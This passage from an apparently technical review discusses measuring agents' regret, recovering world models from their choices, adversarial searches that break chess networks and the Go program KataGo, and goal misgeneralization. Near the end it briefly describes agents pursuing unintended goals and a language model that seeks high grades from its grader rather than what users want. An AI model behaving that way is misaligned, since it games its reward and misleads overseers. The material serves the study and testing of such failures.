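Many later methods use the agent's own record instead of an antagonist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes two such estimates, both based on the agent's predictions of its future reward. *Positive value loss* is the average amount by which results exceed the agent's predictions, counting any shortfall as zero. *Maximum Monte Carlo* is the highest return the agent has had on the level minus its predicted return. The paper calls the first estimate highly biased, because it depends on a policy that may be poor, and says the second reduces some of this bias.

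We can compare both with the true value for a single pull. Suppose each agent correctly predicts its own success rate and has opened the hatch at least once.

| | Always pulls A | Always pulls B |
|---|---|---|
| True additive regret | 0 | 0.20 |
| Positive value loss | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Positive value loss is nearly the same for the optimal agent and the other one. Maximum Monte Carlo ranks them correctly but is 0.3 too high for both, because it treats one lucky success as a result the agent could achieve every time. PAIRED has the same problem if the antagonist has opened the hatch once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can draw training toward tasks where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

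Luck of this kind matters less in the mazes that most of these papers use, where an action always has the same effect. The more serious error there is underestimating regret. If an agent has never solved a maze and doesn't expect to, its highest return and the return it predicts are both about zero, and so is the estimated regret. But if the maze has a solution, the true regret is as high as it can be.

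Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked the two estimates on a simulated robot that has to drive to a target without hitting anything. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. On a solvable level with no randomness, the best possible success rate is 100%, so a good estimate of regret should fall as the robot's success rate rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly, and positive value loss was so noisy that it gave high scores to many levels the robot had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its own reward poorly because it sees so little of its surroundings. Training on high-regret levels still seems sound, since training with nearly exact regret on solvable levels worked about as well as the best method they tried.

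Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one of their environments, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. A program that edits and replays difficult levels trained the mouse well when it used exact regrets, but did worse than choosing levels at random when it estimated regret from the highest return so far. High returns were hard to reach by chance on the levels that mattered most, so the regret estimates for those levels were too low.

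*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimate of regret that doesn't need a high return on every hard level. It compares the highest value the agent predicted at any point in an attempt with how the attempt went, so an agent that gets close to the exit and then wanders off has a high estimated regret. In mazes where the agent may need a key to unlock a door, agents trained with this estimate did much better than those trained with older estimates. The estimate is set to zero for any level the agent has never solved, because such a level may be unsolvable. That is reasonable for training, but a tester who relied on it would miss every solvable goal at which the agent always fails.

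Testing a finished agent is easier in one respect, because the tester needs regrets for fewer levels and can use more compute on each. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, a method that trains a new agent from scratch on each level and treats that agent's score as the best achievable. This often takes too much compute to do during training, but it may be practical for a test with a few hundred levels.

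### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a tester draws 300 goals at random and the agent's regret is within the limit on all of them. If the agent failed on 1% of all goals, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *N* goals without a failure, the bound is about 3/*N*, so 3,000 goals would lower it to 0.1%.

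The result does not bound regret on the worst goal. In an earlier example, an agent got only one of the 378 bets in the lever world wrong, but its regret on that bet was almost 1. A test of 300 random draws has a 45% chance of missing that bet.

Here the tester could ask about all 378 bets, but this isn't possible for the full class of goals. Twenty pulls can produce 2²⁰ different sequences of openings and jams, and any set of these sequences can be a goal. There are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ such sets, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Even five pulls give about 4 billion. Cifuentes points out this doubly exponential growth.

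Drawing goals uniformly from this class would be nearly useless. Suppose a computer tosses a coin for each order to decide whether to include it in a set, and the agent bets on whether 20 pulls of A will produce an order in that set. The set's probability is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so even a wrong bet has a regret below 4%. An agent that knew nothing about *p* would pass 300 of these bets under a regret limit of 5%. A low failure rate is therefore little evidence of competence unless the goals come from a distribution on which such an agent would often fail.

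Random samples are better suited to average-case premises. Since every regret lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true average regret is at most 0.07 above the average in a random sample of 300 goals. The tester would need about 15,000 goals to reduce this margin to 0.01 for every possible distribution of regrets.

Measuring success on the worst few percent of goals is a compromise between measuring the average and measuring the worst case. Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select those on which it did worst. They then run the agent again on the selected levels and report its average success rate in the new runs. In their tests, several training methods had similar averages over all the levels but differed on the worst ones.

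The second set of runs is necessary because picking the levels with the worst results also picks those where the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every level. After ten runs on each of 10,000 levels, the worst 1% of levels will have an average success rate of about 28%. When the agent tries those levels again, it will succeed about 70% of the time.

### Searching for failures with an adversary

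For a worst-case premise, a tester should also search for failures. A search program can start from the random goals with the highest regret, make small changes to them, and keep any changes that raise the regret. It can also learn to build difficult levels, as in PAIRED. Once new runs have confirmed the highest regret it finds, that value is a lower bound on the worst case. Goals found by the search shouldn't count toward the average, because they don't come from the stated distribution.

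A search can find only the failures that occur in mazes it can produce. In another environment used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, and it may learn to go to the corner instead. If every starting maze has its cheese in the corner and the search can't move it out, the search will never expose this habit. When the search could move the cheese, training on the mazes it found could prevent the habit, even if every starting maze had its cheese in the corner.

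An adversary may also settle on regret that no agent could avoid. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) gives an example in which the agent can't reduce its regret of 1 on some T-shaped mazes, but can reduce its regret on ordinary mazes, which is at most 0.9. An adversary that looks only for the highest regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes. If the premise is about what an agent can do with the information it has, the tester should compare the agent with the best agent that has the same information, and then search again.

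### Testing the diagnostic goals

The recovery theorems need only a short list of diagnostic goals, and a tester may be able to try all of them. Nayebi notes that the length of the list grows in proportion to

(number of pulls per bet) × (number of actions) × (number of states)².

With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For each combination, a bet on 20 pulls has 21 possible values of *k*, which makes 42,000 bets in total. A program can be asked all of them, though that would be a lot to ask a person. Searching only for the switching points would take fewer questions, but it isn't enough to check the premise, because the agent may also make mistakes far from those points.

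If the tester knows the transition probabilities, they can calculate the regret of the agent's choice from its first action alone. Richens and colleagues scored agents this way in a randomly generated world of the size above. Each goal had the agent bet on one of two runs, such as three openings in a row or one jam, so the best achievable score was the probability of the likelier run. Calculation is the only practical method for long runs, because they happen too rarely for anyone to measure an agent's success rate by observation. With *p* = 0.7, a run of 100 openings happens about three times in 10¹⁶ attempts.

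However, the first action shows only what the agent chose. An agent that bets correctly but never returns to Ready still fails the goal, so the tester should also watch some complete attempts at shorter goals.

A tester who doesn't know *p* can estimate it by pulling the lever. A thousand pulls give *p* to within about 0.03, which is enough to identify the right choice in every bet except the nearly even ones, where a wrong choice matters least. The tester needs this direct measurement of the world, even in a test for a world model, because checking whether the agent meets the premise requires an independent standard.

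If the agent passes every diagnostic goal, the theorem applies and the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities. If it fails, we can't conclude that it has no model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have learned a model and still do badly because it makes planning mistakes.

### Errors that give false results

An agent can pass because the test goals are too similar to those it trained on. Its regret would then rise as the goals became less familiar, so testers should hold back whole kinds of goals, not just random examples. For example, an agent trained on bets with up to 20 pulls could face bets with 50. In experiments by Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED agents and agents trained on random mazes both did well on mazes with more or fewer blocks than in training. But in a labyrinth designed by a person, the PAIRED agents succeeded 40% of the time and the others never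 did. Varying only the number of blocks would not have revealed this difference.

An agent can also pass while pursuing the wrong goal. The mouse that always goes to the top left corner has no regret in any maze where the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the test mazes, the mouse can fail all of those and still have an average regret of 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent can pass an average-case test whenever the share of mazes that reveal the wrong goal is no larger than the average regret the test allows. A limit on worst-case regret excludes the mouse if the class contains a maze where going to the corner produces more regret than the limit.

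To detect this error, the tester should score the agent on both goals in environments where they require different actions. If the mouse reaches the corner quickly but misses the cheese, it can navigate well and has learned the wrong goal. If it reaches neither, it probably can't find its way. This test is difficult to design because the tester has to think of the other goal first, or rely on a search that happens to find such an environment.

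A third error makes an agent look worse than it is: the agent may know how often the hatch opens but misread the instruction. The bets can help distinguish misreading from ignorance. An agent with a somewhat wrong estimate of *p* still gets the easy bets right, such as whether the hatch will open at all in 20 pulls, while an agent that confuses "at most" with "more than" gets even those wrong. A subtler misreading is harder to detect. If *p* = 0.7 and the agent reads "more than *k*" as "at least *k*", it switches at 15 instead of 14, just as it would if it slightly overestimated *p*.

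The tester can check whether the agent has the necessary knowledge by stating the same goal in several ways, or in a format used in the agent's training. If the regret disappears when only the wording changes, the agent had the knowledge. It still fails a premise that includes the original wording, because a goal-conditioned policy takes the instruction as part of its input. But it may satisfy the same premise with the goals reworded, and the recovery theorem would then apply to the agent together with whatever translates the instructions into the new wording.

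## What tests of trained neural agents have found

To test a recovery theorem on an agent, researchers have to measure both the agent's regret on the goals in the premise and the accuracy of the model an observer recovers from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues measured both in a small experiment published with their 2025 theorem. Most other tests measure only performance, but several show which premises trained agents can or can't satisfy.

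### A planner in a world of 20 states

The experiment used a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five different states, so an agent had to choose suitable actions to reach a particular state. Every agent first explored the world at random and built a model from what it observed. Richens and colleagues trained 10 agents on each of 11 amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The error bars on the averages come from differences between the 10 agents' random walks.

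Each agent then chose between pairs of runs, such as several openings in a row and a few jams in a row. The observer recovered each transition probability from the point where the agent's choice switched. The maximum goal depth ranged from 10 to 600.

At every amount of experience and every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals, so they failed every worst-case premise with a limit below 1. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. The models were still fairly accurate, and the table gives their average error for some of the settings.

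| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

An agent with a good model can fail badly on a single goal because small errors in its probabilities compound over long runs. Suppose lever A opens the hatch with probability 0.7 and otherwise jams, and the agent believes the probability is 0.72. Given a choice between 100 openings in a row and 26 jams in a row, the agent picks the openings, although the jams are about 80 times as likely. Its regret is 0.99. But across the 100 goals in which the number of jams ranges from 1 to 100, the agent chooses wrongly only for 26 to 29 jams, and its average regret is 0.03.

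Lu and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If a deterministic agent responds only to its goal and the present state and is not optimal, then for every regret limit below 1 there is a deep enough goal on which it exceeds that limit. A worst-case premise that covers goals of any depth therefore excludes all such agents except optimal ones.

Average regret was much more informative in the experiment. For each agent, Richens and colleagues estimated the greatest depth at which its average regret was at most 0.04. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, the same rate as the error bound in the worst-case theorem. Nayebi's later theorem bounds average error by average regret on similar bets, which gives a reason to expect such a pattern in other worlds.

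The square-root pattern describes how error differs between better and worse agents, not what happens when the same agent is asked deeper questions. In the table, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 hardly changes the error, while giving the agent 20 times as much experience cuts it by a factor of five. Estimating probabilities by simple counting would improve about as much with the extra experience. The world has 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent visits each about 100 times on average in 10,000 steps. If an event has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency in 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average. The observer seems to recover the agent's own estimates almost exactly, and the agent's data limits how accurate those estimates can be.

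Richens and colleagues built the agents with such estimates. According to their appendix, each agent stores a model, uses it to compare the probabilities of the two runs, and acts on the result. The appendix describes no neural network. The experiment therefore shows that the recovery method works on an agent that has a model and makes mistakes, but not that training an agent to achieve goals gives it a model.

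The world is also tiny, with only 2,000 transition probabilities, and a random walk soon visits almost all of it. An agent that browses the web or drives a car will never see most of the situations it could face. The error bars show how much the results vary between random walks, not between worlds.

### Larger worlds and neural networks

Lu and colleagues ran similar experiments in another world with 20 states and then in a maze with 625. Their agents also plan on a model built from random walks, so these experiments don't test neural networks either. In a new step, the observer certifies transitions one at a time by checking whether the agent's answers are compatible with the true probability, so the observer must know that probability or have a good estimate of it.

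The recovered probabilities were more accurate for certified transitions than for the rest, partly because the check rejects answers that conflict with the truth. The agent's behavior in the maze is better evidence. When Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. A single regret bound for the whole maze would have hidden this difference.

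Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, came closer to testing neural agents. They trained networks by *model-free* reinforcement learning, which neither gives the agent a model of its environment nor trains it to predict the next state. The networks learn *Q-values*, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring for each state and goal. If these estimates are consistent, an action's Q-value equals the reward in the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there, averaged over the states the action may lead to. An observer who knows the rewards, the policy and the Q-values can search for transition probabilities that satisfy this equation, which Letcher and colleagues call *P-learning*.

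An observer can learn much more from Q-values than from actions. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 if the hatch is open at the next step and nothing after that. If an optimal agent pulls A, the observer learns only that *p* is at least *q*. But the agent's Q-value for pulling A is 0.7, which is *p* itself. The theorem that an observer can learn only trivial bounds from immediate goals therefore doesn't apply to one who can read Q-values. Letcher and colleagues proved that in a finite world with chance events, exact Q-values for as many goals as there are states are almost always enough to recover every probability. If nothing happens by chance, one goal is almost always enough.

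One test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agents trained on moving the fingertip to four points at the same distance from the center. Their Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. A possible explanation is that P-learning compares the values of successive states, so an error that both share may largely cancel.

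Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, on three goals the original agents had never been trained on: reaching a point twice as far away, putting the joints at certain angles, and reaching a certain speed. The new policies were nearly optimal. Agents that did better on their original goals also had more accurate models. Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98.

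This is good evidence that a network can acquire an accurate model by learning to achieve goals. However, the observer needs access to the Q-values, which many agents don't compute, and Letcher and colleagues haven't tested the method on very large finite worlds. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, they trained one agent on positions and another on speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents with different goals can learn similar models. Another possible explanation is that the recovery method introduced the same error into both models.

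No one appears to have published an attempt to recover transition probabilities from a large language model's choices. The theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues covers agents that follow instructions in language, but their experiments don't test it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for a simpler setting, in which a model must act without knowing which of two states the world is in. The test uses many different prompts about each case and checks whether one number, representing the model's belief, predicts all the responses. If no such number exists, the model has no coherent belief for an observer to recover.

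If the prompt tells a language model that lever A opens the hatch 70% of the time, correct lever bets show only that the model can read and calculate. The test would be more informative if the model had to pull the levers itself to learn the odds, or if the bets were about something it learned in training.

### Chess models that almost never break the rules

Researchers have looked for world models in networks trained on records of board games. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites a network trained on Othello as evidence that predicting sequences can lead a network to represent a world. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests whether such networks learn the rules of chess well enough to follow them in every position.

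Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on lists of moves. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. They then let each network play against an adversary. At every turn, the adversary picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained to predict the next move in 16 million human games did better, making an illegal move in about 39%. But these games began with 10 moves from a game in the network's training data. When they began with 20 random moves, the figure rose to 67%, and with 60 it was 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed reliable because it mostly plays good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. Many of the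 networks also became very unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data, though the rules of chess don't depend on a game's length.

These networks would satisfy an average-case premise with a small tolerance, but all 24 would fail a worst-case premise. The experiment also supports the distinction between recoverable information and a working model. A simple decoder could read the position of the pieces from a network's internal activity, but its success had little to do with whether the network's next move was legal. Many of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the network broke the rules even when the relevant facts could be decoded correctly from its activity.

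### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. A lack of ability can't explain these losses, though it might explain the failures of the chess networks, which were small. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The best-known attack, the *cyclic attack*, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human experts learned to use this attack too.

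Amateurs beat this adversary, so a strong player should win almost every game against it. That gives an estimate close to 1 for the best achievable success rate, and KataGo's normalized regret against the adversary was therefore about 0.97.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses for KataGo. The first, which KataGo's developer had introduced, starts a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The second alternates for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaces KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the older design focused too much on small areas of the board to judge large rings correctly.

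Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries after each defense. KataGo looks ahead by searching, which the table measures in *visits* per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
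| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo against known attacks protected it from them. For example, the 2022 adversary never beat the version that had practiced on cyclic positions. But new adversaries found other attacks, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo. The one that won 91% of its games used a trick that involved no ring of stones, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Most of the others used new forms of the cyclic attack. People find all these forms about equally easy to handle, so KataGo had probably not learned the general idea that people use.

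More search usually helped the program defend itself. The adversary that won 81% of its games when the program used 512 visits won only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge such positions.

These results also show that an agent's failure to meet a premise isn't evidence that it lacks a model or a planner. KataGo's designers built in the rules of Go and a search procedure that uses them, so it has a perfect model of what each move does to the board. It makes mistakes because its network evaluates some positions incorrectly.

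Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computing power it takes to train a successful adversary. A competence premise could similarly require low regret in every environment that a search using a stated amount of computing power can find. This is weaker than a worst-case premise, which nobody can verify for a game like Go, but it covers failures that random testing would almost never find.

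### Capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues described examples in 2022. In one, they trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

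This agent can pass an average-case test, like the mouse that always goes to the corner of its maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved in 2025 that training against the worst case rules this out. If an agent can see which level it is in, and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, it loses at most ε on average under any mix of levels, even one in which the coin is never at the end. If the adversary that chooses the levels finds only nearly the worst ones, the guarantee weakens in proportion to what it misses.

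The guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in every level the adversary can produce. It also depends on using regret. Suppose training instead maximizes the lowest reward in any level, and in one level the coin is so far away that even the best agent earns almost nothing. That level then determines the score, so training does little to reward finding the coin in the others.

Training methods only approximate this ideal. In the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal when few levels distinguished it from the intended one. Agents trained on levels with high estimated regret learned the wrong goal less often, especially with the more advanced methods, but sometimes still did.

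Some preferences don't affect an agent's regret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in small grids. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door, it succeeded every time. Another grid had two equally good routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The researchers report that such useless objects systematically influenced the agent. But an agent that always takes the route with the key has zero regret, since the other route is no better. Even a premise that limits worst-case regret to zero would allow this preference, so detecting it requires looking at the agent's choices as well as its score.

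A similar problem arises when a language model learns to seek high grades for its answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this model scores the same as one that aims to give users what they want. To tell the two apart, a tester would need cases where the grader rewards something else, just as moving the coin showed which goal the game agent was pursuing.

### Task lengths and unfamiliar games

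Broader tests of AI agents resemble other premises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time it takes skilled people. It then fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, usually in software. The agent's *time horizon* is the length at which this curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

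This measure combines a success threshold with an average. An agent with a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks might succeed half the time on each task, or always succeed on half of them and never on the rest. Like other thresholds, it also limits regret. If the average success rate is 80%, the average normalized regret on those tasks is at most 0.2.

The conclusions of the recovery theorems don't follow from such a score, though, because the tasks are not the bets that the theorems use. Task length is also different from goal depth. A task that takes a person all day because it requires reading a lot of code may have only a few sub-goals that must come in order, while a ten-minute task may consist of hundreds of small steps.

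ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures something closer to *learning competence*. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Wasted early moves therefore lower the score, just as they count against an agent in a regret bound that includes the learning period.

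Comparing agents with people makes the benchmark practical, but people aren't the best possible learners, so the score doesn't measure regret as the theorems define it. The games also require the player to work out the goal, which the theorems take as given. A low score alone doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the controls or the goal.

### Which premises current agents meet

The table compares these results with the main kinds of premise. "Untested" means that there appears to be no published test.

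| Premise | Current evidence |
|---|---|
| Success threshold, on average over ordinary tasks | The strongest agents meet it for many long software tasks |
| Low average regret on bets about transitions | Small planners with enough experience meet it; untested for large language models |
| Low regret on every goal up to a given depth | The small planners fail it; untested for large language models |
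| Success in every position or against every opponent | Chess networks and superhuman Go programs fail it |
| Low regret wherever the intended goal and a similar one conflict | Agents in simple grid worlds often fail it, but less often after training on high-regret levels |
| Low regret compared with the best possible learner | Small networks trained on simple tasks come close; untested for large language models |
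| Near-optimal choices under every mixture of local interventions | Untested for neural agents |

Testing average regret on a fixed set of bets looks like the most useful next step. Probably no large network can satisfy a worst-case premise, judging by the results in chess and Go. Task lengths are easy to measure, but no theorem connects them to an agent's internals. A large language model might well have low average regret on bets about a small world it has explored, and Nayebi's theorem would then give the accuracy of the world model an observer can recover from its answers.
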